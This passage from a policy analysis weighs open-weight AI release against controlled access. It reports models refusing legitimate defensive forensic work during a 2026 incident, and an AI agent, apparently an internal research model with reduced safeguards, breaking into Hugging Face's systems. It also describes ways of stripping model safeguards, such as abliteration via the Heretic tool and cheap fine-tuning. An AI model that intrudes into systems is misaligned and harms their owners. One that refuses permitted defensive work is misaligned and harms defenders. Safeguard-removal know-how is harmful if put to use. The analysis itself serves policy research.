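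Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), which imply average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of controlled access, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start therefore adds more to the defenders' expected ability at that date. Withholding it gives the adversaries an advantage exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. But opportunistic offenders, whom the API control stops most effectively in the worked example, hardly look for substitutes. Their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them almost the whole ability.

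A defender-first window helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's μ of 2.5 means defenders take about five months on average. With that value, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time and a four-month window 50%. The four-month case matters because a developer cannot keep a window open longer than a competitor takes to publish a comparable model. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time.

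Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

These percentages are shares of the assumptions Commey chose to test, not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including both substitution times and the harm done by people who would offend only if a model were public.

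The result for safeguarded open weights also relies on Commey's doubtful assumption, in the main set of combinations, that removable safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. Opportunistic offenders don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because somebody else has usually published a copy without them. If the safeguards deter very few people, safeguarded release loses much of its advantage over controlled access. Commey also holds λ_S fixed, although it depends partly on other developers. One company withholding a model may delay adversaries very little, but several companies withholding together could delay them much longer.

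### Whether restriction pushes misuse out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models can reduce what authorities see without reducing risk proportionally. Countries without the chips to train their own models depend on open ones. If governments restrict those models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules.

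Gomes's evidence is that people evade similar restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Neither case is strong evidence about offenders, because chip smugglers are highly committed and the employees had an easy, legal substitute. Both show that some displacement occurs, but not how much.

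A restriction that pushes some people out of sight does more harm than good only if those people become much more harmful. In the worked example, the API control would raise total harm only if each person who switched did more than 3.2 times as much harm as before when the gap between API and open models is wide, or 1.8 times as much when it has closed. OxyContin users who moved to heroin may have passed such a threshold, but offenders who move to an open model are less likely to. Losing monitoring could matter for a long-running plot that a provider would have reported to the police, but much less for a single fake image.

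Gomes also points out that researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an API model, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Restricting open models therefore leaves that route available. The routes differ, though, because an API provider can inspect the training examples, close the account and delete the altered model.

Gomes would put controls in the chips that run models rather than restrict the models themselves. Secure components in new chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and report at intervals. Chips that failed to report would be limited. He accepts that older chips would stay outside the scheme for years and that it needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers. It would also miss most everyday misuse. Of the models in the 10a Labs study, 41% had between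 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on ordinary laptops. The controls therefore suit large models such as Kimi K3 far better than small ones such as voice-cloning programs.

### Hosting platforms as control points

Most people get open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels showing that someone had removed their safeguards. Many had gone through "abliteration", which alters a model's parameters so that it can no longer refuse. According to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026.

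The main reason for the growth is a free program called Heretic, which reduced abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new uncensored models per month before Heretic appeared in late 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards.

Uncensored models came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which published only one, so removing individual accounts would have little effect. Distribution is more concentrated. Other accounts compress the models to run on home computers, and three of them made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs identified. Hugging Face no longer hosts the second-largest of these three accounts, but 10a Labs says its 936 copies still exist elsewhere.

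Like the methamphetamine suppliers, these accounts are probably replaceable, since at least 1,000 others already do the same work and much of it is automatic. Removing the most convenient copies could still deter opportunistic users. 10a Labs counted 1,643 programs on GitHub that relied on uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, which installs a model with one command, and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New programs appeared more often from mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before Heretic increased the supply of models. This suggests that difficulty of installation limited use more than a shortage of models did.

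The link is a correlation, and most people who write such programs are not offenders. An AI classifier labelled a quarter of the programs explicitly malicious, but nobody checked the labels by hand.

Hugging Face's rules ban models designed for cyberattacks, but it enforces them unevenly. 何 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese article *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that in early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive operations. It left up other unrestricted models from the same uploader, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to platforms hosting too many models to test each one. Removing models by their labels would catch careless uploaders, but others would learn to choose blander names, as nudify apps have done in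 app stores.

Hugging Face has more control over tools that run on its own site, which it calls Spaces. Users do not need a powerful computer to run them, and Hugging Face can block the output. *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics' audit of image-editing Spaces, found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of them. Of the requests AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Moderating Spaces would affect the opportunistic users who, as the example shows, are easiest to stop, although many could use a nudify site instead.

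Companies that rent out computing power or run open models for customers are in a similar position. The Combating Terrorism Center article proposes extending legal duties to them. This is the only proposal here that would affect a service selling access to an altered Kimi K3, but it would not affect models small enough to run on a laptop.

### The decision to release

The developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights is the only control that covers every later user. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, so it has some influence on at least one important developer. They recommend that developers set stricter limits before publishing weights than before offering the same model through an API. They also recommend judging the risk by where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables and how well society could cope.

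*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model in stages as they demonstrate its safety. No common standard obliges them to, and the paper notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. As with DNA screening, the least careful supplier determines how much protection the others provide. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models for cyber risk so far do not cover open ones.

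Delaying the release of weights may be easier to agree on than never releasing them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after offering the model through its own service, which left defenders almost no time. OpenAI took 264 days to release the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. Developers would lose some customers by waiting several months, but the wide-gap column would apply for longer.

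### Refusals that hinder defenders

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

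No person set out to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion was not misuse. OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. But the refusals would have been the same if a criminal had been responsible. The safeguards blocked a legitimate use of unusually high value, which in Anderljung and Hazell's formula is a far larger loss than refusing a student's question.

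How often this happens is unknown. Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to run a large open model, but a small hospital would not. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models can help fend off millions of attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both claims are plausible, because a model can help an expert team investigate an attack without getting a hospital to install its updates.

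Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves, but it does not want API companies to drop their safeguards. Commey proposes an emergency mode in which a provider confirms responders' identities, lifts some restrictions for them one case at a time, and keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Under either option, refusals would hinder defenders less, and the safeguards would stay in place for everyone else.

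### Tiered access

Some API companies already offer different levels of access to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, initially went only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

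The arrangement limits identity checks to customers who want the riskiest abilities. A novelist or an accountant can use Fable without an identity check, and an approved security company avoids refusals. A single set of rules for all customers would be either too strict for the security company or too loose for an unknown user. Anthropic can also withdraw access from a Mythos customer who abuses it.

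Tiered access has weaknesses that follow from evidence on other controls. Approval is given to an organisation, so it does not stop someone who steals its API key. It may also exclude the people who most need help, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software. Approval takes time, so an organisation that first applies during an attack may get access too late.

The closest substitute for a restricted API model may be another company's API model rather than an open one. Developments Today, citing AISI's tests, reports that other top models may already have abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's. If one of them has weaker safeguards, an offender can switch to it without installing anything. Tiers therefore work best when all the leading providers use them, and they delay offenders only until open models catch up. If the gap stays at the six to seven months Epoch AI measured, open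 models would match the closed models of April 2026 by about the end of that year.

The restriction's effect depends on what defenders do in that time. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the White House said the work had begun but gave no figures for how long repairs took.
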